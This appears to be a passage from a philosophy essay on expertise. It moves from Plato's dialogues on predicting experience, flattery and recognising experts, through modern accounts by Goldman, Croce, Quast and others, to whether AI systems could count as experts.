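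### What the argument proves

If the argument is sound, advice about what will help someone needs a standard beyond how it seems to that person when he receives it. A patient may find a physician's forecast absurd and later have the experience it described. It doesn't follow that the standard must lie beyond how things seem to anyone at any time, since in the examples of the wine, the music and the banquet, how things later seem to the layman determines whether the forecast was right.

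Suppose, with invented figures, that the lyre-player is about to taste ten wines. Before each one, he and the vintner both predict whether it will taste sweet or dry to him. He is right about six and she is right about nine. He alone reports how each wine tasted, so nobody overrules his perception. The vintner is still the better judge of what he will taste, and he has good reason to let her choose the eleventh. She was wrong once, so calling her "the measure" would overstate her accuracy, but Socrates needs only the claim that some people predict better than others.

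The argument therefore counts against using the recipient's immediate approval as the standard, but not against using later approval. Later experience can even refute a claim about causes, if someone arranges the right comparison. Reports from Haygarth's patients refuted Perkins's claim about metal in this way, although no patient could have refuted it from his own case.

Later experience has a weakness as a standard, because the advice can shape the experience. If a vintner's praise makes a wine taste sweeter, as talk of wonderful cures helped Haygarth's rods to work, then her forecast has helped produce the result meant to test it. The customer's judgement of the wine on Tuesday then depends partly on his opinion of her advice on Monday.

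The fever example is less clear than the wine example. Keeling assumes that someone with a fever must feel hot, and so reads the physician as predicting a sensation. But people often shiver while a fever is rising. If the patient has a fever but feels cold, the physician was right about his illness and wrong about how he would feel. To count that as a success for the physician, we need a standard that doesn't depend on how things seem to the patient at any time. Socrates' argument doesn't supply one, because he treats getting a fever and becoming hot as a single prediction.

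A city, too, may never realise that a bad law harmed it, or may blame the harm on something else. Socrates treats benefit to a city as a matter of fact about which the whole city can be wrong, but he relies here on everyone agreeing with this. The argument from predictions can't establish it, because a city that remains pleased with its laws will not think any of its predictions has failed.

| Question | Whose opinion settles it in the restricted position | Whose opinion counts after the argument from predictions |
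|---|---|---|
| Does this wine taste sweet to me now? | Mine | Mine, as far as this argument goes |
| Will this wine taste sweet to me tomorrow? | Mine | The better predictor's, subject to how it tastes to me tomorrow |
| What will cure me? | Nobody's merely because he holds it; some people know better | As before |
| Will this law benefit the city? | Nobody's merely because he holds it; some advisers know better | As before |
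| Is this law just? | The city's | The city's, as far as this argument goes |

Socrates says that he has not refuted the doctrine for present experience. He thinks it is harder, and perhaps impossible, to show that people's momentary feelings, and the opinions that come from them, are untrue, and he allows that those who call such perceptions knowledge may be right. He goes on to examine the theory of constant change that is supposed to support their view, and later in the dialogue he directly attacks the claim that perception is knowledge. The argument from predictions does not depend on the outcome of either discussion, because a doctor can know that a patient's pain will ease tomorrow without disputing how much it hurts today.

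The argument from predictions doesn't apply to judgements about justice either, though for a different reason. A city that calls a law just isn't predicting anything, so no later event can show that it was wrong. Plato himself did not accept that cities settle what is just. In the digression, he has Socrates describe two patterns of life, one divine and happy, the other godless and wretched, and say that unjust people grow like the godless one whether they realise it or not. Keeling counts this as a rejection of the relativist view of justice. But Socrates asserts it without deriving it from anything Protagoras has accepted. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument from predictions and still hold that an adviser can tell a city what a law will do to it, but can't know better than the city whether the law is just.

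## Plato on flattery and on how a layman could recognise an expert

If Plato's argument from predictions is sound, a physician can know better than a patient how the patient will feel next week. But the patient still has to choose a physician, and the most convincing candidate may know no medicine. Plato discusses this problem in the *Gorgias* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1925), a dialogue named after a famous teacher of public speaking from Sicily.

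### The orator and the doctor

Socrates tells Gorgias that when a city appoints doctors or shipbuilders it has to choose the most skilful person, so orators have no advice to give. Gorgias replies that Athens owes its harbours and walls to the advice of the politicians Themistocles and Pericles, not to its craftsmen. He says he has often gone with his brother, a doctor, to see patients who refused medicine or surgery, and has persuaded them by rhetoric alone when the doctor couldn't. He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed in speeches for the post of physician in any city, an orator who wanted the post would get it.

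Persuading a patient is very different from persuading an assembly to appoint you as a doctor. At the bedside, the doctor has chosen the treatment and Gorgias gets the patient to accept it. Even someone who cares only about truth should welcome his help, because correct advice can't cure a patient who ignores it. In the assembly, the orator takes the job of city physician from the doctor, even though he knows no medicine.

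Socrates draws out what the second boast implies:

1. Before a crowd, the orator is more convincing about health than the doctor.
2. "A crowd" here means people who don't know about health. The orator would not be more convincing to people who do.
3. The orator isn't a doctor, so he lacks the doctor's knowledge.
4. So, among people who don't know, someone who doesn't know can be more convincing than someone who does.
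5. So the orator has no need to learn the truth about any subject. He needs only a device for appearing, to the ignorant, to know more than the experts.

Gorgias cheerfully accepts this and says it is convenient to have to learn only one art. He does say that an orator shouldn't use his skill to rob doctors of their reputation, just as a boxer shouldn't hit his father. But this rule protects the audience only if the orator chooses to follow it.

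Socrates has already got Gorgias to agree that there are two kinds of persuasion, one that gives people knowledge and one that gives them only belief, which may be false. An orator can't teach a large jury about right and wrong in the short time he has, so he leaves them with only belief. A juror can't tell from feeling convinced whether he has gained knowledge or only belief.

The argument shows that an adviser can win over an audience without knowing the subject. Winning can still be some evidence of knowledge, depending on who competes. Suppose a city holds ten contests for physician, each between a doctor and a layman. Nine of the laymen are poor speakers and lose, and the tenth, Gorgias, wins. The assembly has picked the doctor nine times out of ten, so a newcomer could reasonably trust its choices. But laymen who want the post now have a reason to take lessons from Gorgias. If they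 all do so and win, holding the post becomes a sign that someone isn't a doctor. In the dialogue, Socrates suspects that several people in the room already hope to become Gorgias's pupils.

### Crafts and flattery

Polus, a younger orator, asks Socrates what he thinks rhetoric is. Socrates calls it a branch of flattery, and a knack for producing pleasure rather than an art. He bases this on the difference between being in good condition and only seeming to be. Many people seem healthy, he says, and only a doctor or trainer could easily tell that they aren't, and the same is true of souls. In his account, four genuine arts aim at actual good condition, and each has a counterfeit that aims at pleasure.

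| Purpose | Genuine art | Counterfeit |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the body fit | Gymnastics | Self-adornment |
| Curing the body | Medicine | Cookery |
| Keeping the soul in good order | Legislation | Sophistry |
| Correcting the soul | Administration of justice | Rhetoric |

Plato's Socrates gives two reasons why cookery is not an art. It aims at what is pleasant and ignores what is best, and a cook can't explain the real nature of what he serves or the cause of its effects. Socrates later adds that a doctor studies the patient's nature and the reasons for each treatment, while a cook relies on his memory of what usually happens.

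The two reasons don't always apply together. A village healer who cares only about her patients' health but has no idea why willow bark eases their pain isn't a flatterer, though she has no art in Socrates's sense. A food scientist who knows exactly why salt and fat please people, and uses that knowledge to sell them crisps, is a flatterer even though he can explain his methods. Most cooks aren't flatterers, since they don't usually pose as doctors.

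Socrates says that if a cook and a doctor had to compete before boys, or men as foolish as boys, over which of them understood healthy food, the doctor would starve to death. He also says that medicine, healthy food and tasty food would all be jumbled together if the body judged cookery and medicine for itself by the pleasure they gave it. A judge who had only pleasure to go by could rank dishes and medicines, but he couldn't tell which were healthy.

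The argument from predictions left open whether illness needs a standard beyond what the patient eventually feels. Socrates's claim that some people only seem healthy implies that it does. Someone with high blood pressure may feel well for years and then die of a stroke in his sleep, without any experience that corrects his opinion of his health. Gorgias accepts the claim without argument, though a strict follower of Protagoras would not. But anyone who feels fine and still gets a check-up from a doctor has accepted it in practice.

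### The doctor on trial

Callicles, an ambitious Athenian, urges Socrates to give the citizens what they want, and warns him that he could end up in court. Plato has Socrates reply that in court he would be like a doctor tried by a jury of children, with a cook as prosecutor. The cook would tell the children that the doctor had cut, burned and starved them and made them drink bitter medicines, while he himself had stuffed them with treats. If the doctor answered that he did it all for their health, the children would shout him down. Plato's readers knew that an Athenian jury had condemned Socrates to death in 399 BC.

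The cook hardly needs to lie, since the doctor did most of these things. The doctor's reply is also true, but it relies on a connection between pain now and health later that the children can't see.

Adults are better judges than children, at least of medicine. They ask surgeons to operate on them because they have seen other people recover, and Socrates himself has told Gorgias that cities appoint the most skilful doctors. Children may also thank the doctor when they grow up.

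Plato's Socrates doubts that Athens will come to thank its honest advisers. He thinks that its past leaders stuffed the city with harbours, arsenals, walls and tribute until it became swollen and diseased. He predicts that when the illness shows, the citizens will blame their advisers at the time and praise Themistocles, Cimon and Pericles, who caused it. Later approval can therefore reward the wrong adviser even when people judge the result correctly, as these citizens do when they see that they are worse off.

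### Only a doctor can test a doctor

The children could avoid the cook's mistake if they had some way of finding out who knows medicine. In the *Charmides* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1927), Plato has Socrates argue that nobody can do this without being a doctor. Critias, a relative of Plato's, has defined temperance, the Greek virtue of self-control and good sense, as a "science of science", or knowledge of knowledge and ignorance. Socrates grants for the sake of argument that such a science exists. He then asks whether it would help anyone to tell a real doctor from an impostor:

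1. Someone who understands only knowledge in general can tell at most that a person knows something, not what he knows.
2. Each science differs from the others by its subject, and the subject of medicine is health and disease.
3. So to test a doctor, we have to find out whether what he says about health and disease is true and whether he treats patients correctly.
4. Nobody can judge either of these things without knowing medicine.
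5. So only a doctor can tell a real doctor from a false one.

Strictly speaking, even a doctor would need more than medicine to test a doctor. Medicine covers health, but recognising something as knowledge belongs to Critias's science, so the tester would have to master both. Critias himself vouches for a doctor at the start of the dialogue, when he gets the young Charmides to come over by presenting Socrates as a man who can cure his headache. Critias thinks this is a trick, but since he knows no medicine, the argument implies that he couldn't have known whether Socrates could cure the headache.

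Socrates says that if people could recognise who knew what, they would live without error. They would do only what they understood, leave everything else to those who knew about it, and run their houses and cities well. But if his argument is right, people can find experts only by luck. Hiring a second doctor to check the first doesn't help, because someone has to check the second.

But step 4 is too strong. It is plausible for a diagnosis or the choice of a drug, which a layman can't assess directly. However, if a doctor says that a fever will be gone by Thursday, the patient can check that claim about health on Thursday. People who couldn't have made a forecast can often see whether it came true. It is harder for them to tell whether the treatment caused the recovery, as the enthusiasm for Perkins's metal rods showed.

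### Teachers, works and reasons

Elsewhere, Socrates recommends tests that he seems to expect laymen to use. In the *Laches* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1924), two fathers want advice about their sons' education. Socrates says their real aim is to improve the young men's souls, so they should find out which of their advisers is skilled at this and has had good teachers. Laches, an Athenian general, objects that some people learn more without teachers than others do with them. Socrates agrees, but says Laches wouldn't trust a self-taught craftsman who couldn't show any good work. An adviser should therefore name teachers who were good themselves and had treated many young people's souls, or else point to people he has made better, whether slave or free.

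In the *Gorgias*, Socrates applies the same tests to public business. Before he and Callicles took on a city's walls or temples, they would have to ask whether they had studied under good builders and had put up many handsome buildings, first with their teachers and then alone. Before offering themselves as public physicians, they would have to ask whether they were healthy themselves and had ever cured anyone. Without that practice, he says, they would be like someone who starts learning pottery on a large wine jar instead of a small pot.

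Checking an adviser's teachers only postpones the problem, because a layman then has to know that the teachers were good. Checking past work is more useful, though how useful depends on the kind of work. Anyone can see that a wall has stood for twenty years, and a patient can usually tell that he has recovered, though not always why. But to see whether a teacher has improved a young man's soul, the fathers would need to know what a good soul is like, and they are asking for advice because they aren't sure. The test therefore works least well for moral experts, whom Socrates most wants to find.

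An adviser can also give reasons, as Socrates expects of any real doctor. Laymen can't judge every reason, but they can notice when two of them conflict. If a healer says on Monday that his tonic works by heating the blood, and on Tuesday prescribes it to cool someone down, his patients can become suspicious without any medical training. Lane (2024), in *Experts in Politics*, explains that Socrates tests supposed experts by seeing whether their claims lead them to contradict themselves. If they can't then defend their account of their own subject, they probably aren't experts. In the *Laches*, Socrates questions two generals about courage in this way and finds that they don't know what it is.

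Such questioning is better at exposing frauds than at finding experts. Perkins could have talked at length about his noxious electrical fluid without contradicting himself, while a good surgeon who is bad at explaining things might soon get confused. Gorgias also trains people to sound as though they have good reasons, so a layman who relied on this test alone might choose the orator again.

### Whether these tests solve the problem

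Lane adapts her list of Socrates's criteria from the philosopher Scott LaBarge's *Socrates and the Recognition of Experts* (1997). She discusses four: arguments that others can test, agreement among experts, credentials, and track record. All four also appear in some form among Goldman's signs for novices. LaBarge's list of Socrates's criteria also includes the ability to teach the skill to someone else. Lane concedes that Socrates sometimes says only experts can apply these criteria, since a layman couldn't reliably tell whether two experts agree. But she points out that at other times he tests experts' explanations himself, while insisting that he isn't an expert.

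This is hard to reconcile with the *Charmides*. If testing someone's knowledge of a subject requires mastery of it, and Socrates sincerely denies having moral knowledge, then he can't test anyone else's claim to have it. Rasmussen (2006), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Plato*, discusses a related conflict between the *Charmides* and the *Apology*, Plato's version of Socrates's defence speech. In the *Apology*, Socrates is wiser than others because he knows that his knowledge is worthless, but in the *Charmides* he can't find any science that would tell people what they do and don't know.

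Henry (2023), in *Socrates the Expert*, argues that Socrates has one kind of expertise, in recognising experts. Henry finds a decision procedure for this in the dialogues and thinks Socrates derives it from a plausible view of what expertise is. This skill supports Socrates's argument that nobody can be an expert in ethics. If Henry is right, a person can learn to recognise experts without first learning all their subjects, and step 4 of the *Charmides* argument is false.

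A more modest answer is that exposing a false expert takes less knowledge than confirming a real one. Suppose that anyone who knows what courage is can explain it without contradicting himself. Then a general who contradicts himself doesn't know what courage is, and Socrates can show this without knowing what it is himself. But consistent answers may still be false, and Socrates couldn't tell. This fits the dialogues well, since he refutes many people and leaves the questions about virtue open. It is less help to a sick man, who may rule out several quacks this way and still not find a doctor.

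Lane also cites Aristotle, who asked in the *Politics* whether only doctors should judge doctors. He distinguished ordinary practitioners, masters of the craft and people with a general medical education, and held that all of them could judge. Lane compares the last group to a gymnastics judge who was never as good as the gymnasts. Aristotle added that the user of a thing sometimes judges it better than its maker, as a guest judges a feast better than the cook. This needn't contradict Plato's claim in the *Theaetetus* that a cook can predict better than a guest how much the guest will enjoy a meal, because Aristotle's guest has already eaten it. But a patient choosing a surgeon for the first time has neither a medical education nor experience of the operation.

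### A crew that doesn't believe in navigation

The assembly in Gorgias's story knows it wants a physician. In Book VI of the *Republic*, Plato describes people who don't realise there is any skill to look for. Socrates compares a city to a ship whose owner is bigger and stronger than his crew, but is rather deaf and short-sighted and knows little about seafaring. The sailors quarrel over who should steer. None of them has learned navigation or can name a teacher, and they insist that nobody can teach it. They try to get control of the ship by persuading the owner or drugging him, and they call anyone who helps them a skilled navigator.

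A true navigator has to study the seasons, the sky, the stars and the winds, but Plato has Socrates say that a crew like this would call him a stargazer and a good-for-nothing. The sailors see him studying the stars, which is evidence of his skill, and take it for idleness. They would themselves fail the test in the *Laches* at once, since they can't point to any teachers or good voyages, but nobody on board thinks of applying it.

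A shipwreck might change the crew's minds. But anyone can hold a course on a calm sea, so they could go a long time without noticing that they lacked a navigator. Even after a wreck, they might blame the weather. To learn anything from their voyages, they would need to compare how ships with and without trained navigators fared in similar storms.

### Whether politics is like navigation

Plato's comparison assumes that governing a city is a skill like steering a ship. *Plato on Democracy and Expertise* reports the philosopher Renford Bambrough's objection that this begs the question, because experts may not be able to settle political questions the way they settle questions about navigation. Lane cites a similar point by James Altham, that knowing how to navigate doesn't give anyone the right to decide where the ship should go. A navigator who can reach both Egypt and Sicily still has to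 ask the passengers which they prefer.

In Plato's *Protagoras*, the sophist Protagoras defends the right of ordinary citizens to give political advice. Socrates observes that when the Athenian assembly discusses buildings or ships, it listens only to builders or shipwrights. If anyone else tries to advise, however rich or handsome he is, people jeer until he gives up or the archers drag him away. But when the assembly discusses how to govern the city, carpenters, cobblers, merchants and nobles all get up to speak, and nobody objects that they were never taught. Socrates concludes that the Athenians don't think political virtue can be taught.

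Protagoras answers with a story. Early humans had fire and crafts, but whenever they gathered in cities they wronged one another and scattered again. So Zeus sent the god Hermes to bring them justice and a sense of shame. Hermes asked whether to give these to everyone or to distribute them like medicine, where one doctor is enough for many laymen. Zeus told him to give them to everyone, because cities couldn't survive if only a few people had them.

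Protagoras also offers evidence from ordinary life that everyone has some justice. People laugh at a man who falsely claims to play the flute well. But if an unjust man tells the truth about himself in public, they think he is mad, because they believe everyone must at least claim to be just. This evidence is weak, because a city might expect all its citizens to claim to be just even if many of them weren't.

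If Protagoras is right that every citizen has some political skill, though, the argument in the *Charmides* doesn't rule out laymen judging political advice, since it accepts that people with a skill can test others who claim it. This defence of democracy doesn't need the measure doctrine, because citizens can judge a speaker by knowing something about justice, and they may still get particular questions wrong.

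Many political decisions require more than knowledge of justice. A citizen may know that breaking a treaty is wrong without knowing how many ships it takes to blockade Syracuse. Even the choice of a ship's destination can depend on practical facts. Passengers who have voted for Egypt may change their minds when a navigator tells them that a winter crossing would probably sink the ship. They are entitled to make the choice, but to choose well they have to work out which of the people advising them is the navigator.

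## Expertise defined by reliability

Plato's true navigator has to study the stars and the winds, but Plato doesn't say how much the navigator has to know, or how often he can be wrong before he is no better than the rest of the crew. The philosopher Alvin Goldman took up both questions in his truth-based account of expertise, which he first published in 2001 and revised in 2018.

In the 2001 version, an expert in a domain has more true beliefs about it than most people, or fewer false ones, or both. Goldman adds an absolute threshold, which he admits is vague. Without one, as Eder and Brössel point out, 49% of a population could be experts on the same subject. Goldman's example is an astronomer who has just discovered a distant planet and knows only three things about it. She knows more about the planet than anyone else, but he doubts this makes her an expert on it.

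Goldman also requires the skill to use this knowledge to answer new questions correctly. This skill matters for advice because clients often ask questions whose answers are not in any textbook, such as what is wrong with a particular patient's knee.

In the 2018 version, an expert is someone who can help others, especially laypeople, solve problems or carry out tasks in a domain when they couldn't do so alone. Goldman thinks that experts in factual subjects can do this because they have more true beliefs and fewer false ones than most people.

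Goldman rejects the reputational account because a capacity can go unused. A doctor who has just moved to a town where nobody knows her can already treat its patients, even if she hides her training. A charlatan can have the reputation without the capacity. Goldman concludes that mere reputation "has little or nothing to do with actual expertise", a passage that Quast (2016) quotes and disputes in *Expertise*.

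### Right answers, wrong answers and blanks

Suppose that Ruth and Owen each get a list of 100 wild mushrooms and have to say which are safe to eat. They may leave blanks. With invented figures, including some for a typical person, the results are:

| | Right | Wrong | Blank | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 75 | 15 | 10 | 83% |
| Owen | 38 | 2 | 60 | 95% |
| Typical person | 30 | 10 | 60 | 75% |

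Ruth has nearly twice as many true beliefs as Owen, but he is more reliable when he gives an answer. To rank them, we have to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with a blank. If each right answer earns a point and each wrong one loses a point, Ruth beats Owen by 60 to 36. If each wrong answer loses five points, Owen wins by 28 to 0. They tie when the penalty is about 2.8 points. A quiz team should pick Ruth, while someone about to cook the mushrooms should ask Owen and throw away any that he doesn't recognise.

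Owen has more true beliefs and fewer false ones than the typical person, so he passes both versions of Goldman's comparison. Ruth has more true beliefs but also more false ones, so she passes the 2001 version, which required either advantage, and fails the 2018 version, which required both.

Croce, in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, rejects both versions, drawing on objections by the philosophers David Coady and Oliver Scholz. The 2001 version is too weak because people can avoid error by having no opinions. Croce imagines a herbalist who suspends judgement on everything in conventional medicine, and so has no false beliefs about an experimental cancer treatment. The oncologists testing the treatment may have several false beliefs about it, but they are still the ones to consult. The 2018 version is too strict because experts take an interest in open questions, on which most people have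 no view, so they are at greater risk of being wrong. Croce therefore drops the condition about false beliefs.

This makes the comparison too easy to pass. Someone who tossed a coin for each mushroom would get about 50 right, well above the typical person's 30, and about 50 wrong. Goldman suggests in a footnote that experts might instead need a fairly high ratio of true beliefs to false ones. Owen's ratio is 19 to 1, Ruth's is 5 to 1 and the coin-tosser's is about 1 to 1. A ratio alone wouldn't be enough, since someone could meet it by answering one easy question correctly and then stopping, but Goldman already requires a substantial number of true beliefs.

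### Democritus and Newton

The Greek philosopher Democritus held that matter consists of atoms. In *What Do Experts Know?*, Fileva says that he may have had more true beliefs about matter than any of his contemporaries, but it doesn't follow that he was an expert on it. Someone can know more about a subject than everyone else and still know too little to be an expert.

Goldman's absolute threshold would exclude Democritus, but Coady thinks Goldman should drop the threshold. Croce illustrates Coady's position with Emma, a young woman in a closed community whose leader claims to heal people by spiritual power. Emma has read an introductory medical textbook. She would fail any reasonable threshold for medical expertise, yet she can correct her neighbours' false beliefs about illness, which is what the 2018 definition requires of an expert. Her neighbours should listen to her rather than to the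 leader. But she is only the best adviser available, and they would have good reason to stop consulting her if a doctor arrived.

A threshold makes it hard to count scientists of the past as experts. Watson, in *Expertise and Cognition*, notes that physicists now reject a substantial portion of what Copernicus, Kepler and Newton believed. The truths of physics haven't changed, so if Newton would fall below the threshold today, he fell below it in his own time. One could set a lower threshold for earlier periods, and Goldman allows that the best physician of the eighth century was plausibly a medical expert for his time. But a threshold low enough for the fifth century BC might readmit Democritus as an expert.

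The skill condition separates Newton from Democritus better. Newton's theory of gravitation isn't exactly true, but he could use it to answer new questions about orbits and tides, often with only a small error. Democritus had no comparable method for learning more about atoms. By this test, Newton was an expert on planetary motion, though not on alchemy, which he also studied for years. Copernicus is a harder case, because his predictions of planetary positions were not much better than those of the older astronomy.

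Critics also object that nobody has an impartial standpoint from which to count anyone's true beliefs. Goldman replies that facts are still facts even when they are hard to discover, sometimes for centuries.

### Trivial truths

Quast raises two difficulties with measuring expertise by counting true beliefs. Many of a person's beliefs about a subject may be irrelevant or insubstantial. A man who has memorised the height of each of the 5,000 trees in a park may have more true beliefs about trees than a forester who knows why they are dying. It may also be impossible to say how many beliefs someone has. A forester who believes that oaks lose their leaves in winter could have one belief, or one for every oak she has seen.

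Goldman agrees that the comparison should cover only propositions that matter for understanding the domain, but he knows of no easy way to identify them. He thinks we can often tell that one person knows more than another without an exact count.

Giving everyone the same list of questions, as with the mushrooms, avoids having to count beliefs, but someone still has to choose the questions. A list of questions about tree heights would put the man with the good memory first. Quast's account of expertise gives the examiner a reason to choose the questions that clients are most likely to ask, while Croce's gives a reason to choose those whose answers explain most about trees.

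### The memory man

Croce's main argument against counting truths concerns Denny, a ski instructor with an extraordinary memory. His brother Brett has to pass a licensing exam in physiology, in which a computer picks 100 multiple-choice questions from a published list of 10,000. Denny memorizes the whole list with its answers. During the exam, Brett sends him screenshots and Denny replies with the answers, including five deliberate mistakes to avoid suspicion. Brett passes with distinction.

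Denny has far more true beliefs about physiology than most people and has shown he can help someone solve problems in it. But he has no idea how the answers fit together, so Croce thinks he is plainly not an expert. Croce therefore defines expertise partly by understanding. An expert can fit a belief into a wider body of beliefs about the subject, see many connections between them, and tell which ones matter.

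Goldman could answer that Denny fails the 2001 skill condition, because Denny would have to guess if the examiners wrote question 10,001. Croce replies to a related defence by supposing that Denny cheats in algebra instead, and also memorises true statements about algebraists' methods. Denny still couldn't do algebra. But this shows only that knowing statements about a skill is different from having it, and Goldman's condition requires the skill itself.

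To test whether understanding matters in its own right, we need an example of someone who reliably answers new questions without it. According to Eder and Brössel, the philosopher Thomas Grundmann offers the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as a real example. Ramanujan found new theorems but couldn't prove them in the form mathematicians of his time required. Grundmann infers that he was an expert who lacked mathematical understanding. Eder and Brössel doubt this, because G. H. Hardy, his host at Cambridge, described his insight in a way that makes it look like a typical case of understanding. They seem to be right, since being unable to write a standard proof is weak evidence that someone doesn't understand how numbers behave.

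Fileva accepts that experts need understanding and adds that they must be able to form justified beliefs without relying entirely on other experts. A pathologist must be able to examine tissue for signs of disease, and a coffee connoisseur must be able to judge a batch by tasting it. A layperson could learn a good deal of cosmology from books and still be unable to make this kind of judgment. Denny can't make it either, since all his answers come from the examiners.

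### Advancing the field

Croce goes further and defines an expert as someone able to contribute to the progress of a discipline. Besides understanding, this takes qualities such as curiosity, perseverance and open-mindedness. He argues that the capacity to help laypeople, which Goldman made central in 2018, is neither sufficient nor necessary for expertise. A grandmother who knows no more about zoology than most people can explain to her grandson how fish breathe, but this doesn't make her an expert. A brilliant chemist who can't explain anything to a beginner is still an expert on chemistry.

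This account allows for researchers who advance a field while holding a false theory. In 1774, Joseph Priestley produced oxygen by heating a compound of mercury, but he misidentified the gas because he accepted the mistaken theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to give off. He nevertheless knew how to make the gas and that a candle burned brightly in it. Croce's definition still involves truth, because he says experts contribute by offering true answers to disputed questions.

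Eder and Brössel object that if contributing to science is a demanding requirement, most doctors, engineers and architects aren't experts, because they use science without adding to it. Fileva makes a similar point about a college teacher who understands a subject well but lacks the will or creativity to do research. She concludes that being able to contribute to a field is enough to make someone an expert, but probably isn't necessary.

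Croce uses a separate term, "epistemic authority", for someone who is more reliable than the person asking and has the patience and tact to answer that person's questions well. The grandmother is an authority for her grandson. In Croce's terms, people seeking advice usually need an authority, and it often doesn't matter to them whether that person is also an expert. A patient with a broken wrist wants a surgeon who will set it correctly, whether or not that surgeon publishes papers.

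### Serving the client's ends

Quast begins by asking why people need the concept of an expert. He answers that people want more than they have the time or ability to get for themselves, so they have to rely on one another, and it is useful to have a word for those competent enough to help. He therefore defines an expert as someone who is more competent than some relevant group and can reliably perform services that members of that group would find difficult. The expert must also have a particular responsibility for providing these services and deserve the credit when the services succeed.

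Quast treats expertise as a relation between an expert, a client and a range of tasks. He says that Robinson Crusoe is probably not an expert while he is alone on his island with no prospect of company, even if he is highly competent. Goldman would say that Crusoe keeps his expertise as long as he keeps his competence. Quast also denies that chess grandmasters are experts unless they teach, and he thinks a person can lose expertise by persistently refusing to serve anyone.

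These results are odd, but they don't mean that the client's approval determines who is an expert. The client's aims determine which services are relevant, and the facts determine whether a service achieves those aims. If a man wants a roof that keeps out the rain, his opinion of the builder has no effect on whether the roof leaks. Quast even allows an expert to serve clients by talking them out of an aim, such as finding the Holy Grail or turning mercury into gold by alchemy. Clients may hate this advice. Similarly, what people plan to do with mushrooms affects whether they should consult Ruth or Owen, but not which mushrooms are poisonous.

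The distinction is harder to draw when a client only wants to feel better, because feeling better is then the result he asked for. Here Quast's account comes close to Protagoras's. Quast could still deny that Elisha Perkins was an expert on pain, because patients reported much the same relief from painted wood as from his metal rods. This suggests that the service wasn't difficult and that Perkins deserved no credit for any special knowledge of metals.

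Quast also recognises a sense of "expert" that depends on reputation, in which someone is an expert if people consider them to fill the role, whether or not they are competent. His example is stock analysts, whom people call experts on future share prices although, he says, their predictions usually fail. He suggests that this sense may be more fundamental than the objective one. But he keeps the objective sense too, since he says that an emergency doctor who isn't competent enough for the post is an expert only by reputation. An investor choosing an analyst still needs to know which sense applies.

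### Experts as informants

Diederik Stapel was an eminent social psychologist who had won many awards. He would work out the theory, hypotheses and design of an experiment, then invent the data instead of running it. The fraud came to light in 2011, and journals retracted 59 of his papers.

Uygun Tunç, in *We Should Redefine Scientific Expertise*, argues that Stapel was an outstanding expert by Goldman's 2001 definition, since he knew a great deal and was very skilled at designing experiments. Yet he was a worse source than an ignorant person who made up numbers at random, because his false results fitted the leading theories and so didn't arouse suspicion. Uygun Tunç proposes that a scientific expert is a reliable informant, someone who answers questions in a domain competently, honestly and completely, a definition that excludes Stapel.

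Goldman could reply that Stapel was an expert who lied, and a journal that wanted to learn how to detect invented data might do well to consult him. But clients act on what an adviser says, not on what he believes, so judging advice by the truth standard requires counting the true answers he gives. If an adviser knows the answers to 95 of 100 questions but lies about 40 of those, his clients get only 55 true answers.

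The proposal also allows a group to be an expert. In a large particle physics experiment, no single person can produce the result or check all the evidence for it. Uygun Tunç holds that such a group is justified in announcing a result if it has reliable ways of producing and checking the evidence, and the members who did the substantive work can see how the evidence supports the result and know how the checks turned out.

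A group can also be more reliable than its members because they correct one another's biases. Uygun Tunç cites a 2020 study by two camps of psychologists who disagreed about how people form stereotypes of social groups. One camp thought people spontaneously judge groups by warmth and competence, while the other thought people go by social status and by how conservative or progressive a group is. The camps agreed on a joint test and found that people spontaneously use warmth, status and beliefs, so each camp had left something out.

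Instruments count only as part of someone's competence. An astronomer may depend on a space telescope that she couldn't calibrate herself, and the reliability of her reports is then due jointly to her, the telescope and the engineers who check it. Uygun Tunç follows the philosopher Edward Craig in distinguishing a good informant, who means to inform people, from a mere source of information. A telescope can only be a source, because it has no intention of informing anyone.

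### Whether an AI system could be an expert

Goldman's definitions refer to beliefs, and people disagree about whether AI systems have any. If we count their answers instead, nothing else in his account rules out AI systems as experts. They can give more right answers than most people, do well on new questions, and help people with problems they couldn't solve alone. In 2018, before the current chatbots existed, Goldman was willing to call Google a kind of expert because it directs people to authoritative sources.

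Quast replies that Google can at most function as an expert without being one. He grants that computer systems can reliably perform difficult services, such as medical diagnosis. But he thinks the credit belongs to their designers, or to the people who supplied the information, because the systems aren't sentient and make no effort. He adds that nobody can hold a system liable for its mistakes.

These objections concern praise and blame more than whether the advice is right. If a doctor and a program each diagnose 95 of 100 new patients correctly, the program's patients are as well informed as the doctor's, even though the program made no effort. Liability matters more in practice. A doctor who could lose her licence has a reason to be careful, and patients she harms can sue her. Patients harmed by a program have to find a hospital or developer that is liable.

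*Experts or Authorities?* considers the view that people should rely on a highly accurate AI system's predictions as they would on an expert's. It argues that such systems can't be experts because they lack the necessary understanding and intellectual abilities. This would be a serious objection if all AI systems were like Denny. We can test whether a system is like Denny by asking it questions that weren't in its training material. If it keeps answering them correctly, it has something that Denny lacks, even if we decide not to call it understanding.

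The same paper argues that a person who successfully uses an AI system can form a hybrid agent with it, and that the hybrid can be an expert. Uygun Tunç's treatment of instruments suggests a similar conclusion. But the hybrid may be less reliable than the system alone. Suppose a system diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly. A doctor reviewing its answers corrects 6 of its 10 mistakes but wrongly overrules 8 of its correct diagnoses, so together they get 88 right. If expertise requires human understanding, the pair may qualify as an expert while the system doesn't, even though patients would do slightly better with the system alone.

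Other recent work puts less weight on the word "expert". Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison between AI systems and human experts against Boisseau's criticism. They say the comparison was meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that something can perhaps be both an expert and a scientific instrument. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, proposes treating AI, where appropriate, as if it were a human giving testimony, which lets philosophers ask when to believe an AI system without first deciding what it is.

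Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) go further in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* and call large language models epistemic agents, meaning that they can pursue knowledge-related goals autonomously and actively shape what people know. They stress that the models' reliability and calibration matter. An adviser is usually called well calibrated if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Calibration would help someone with a basket of mushrooms judge which answers are safe to act on.

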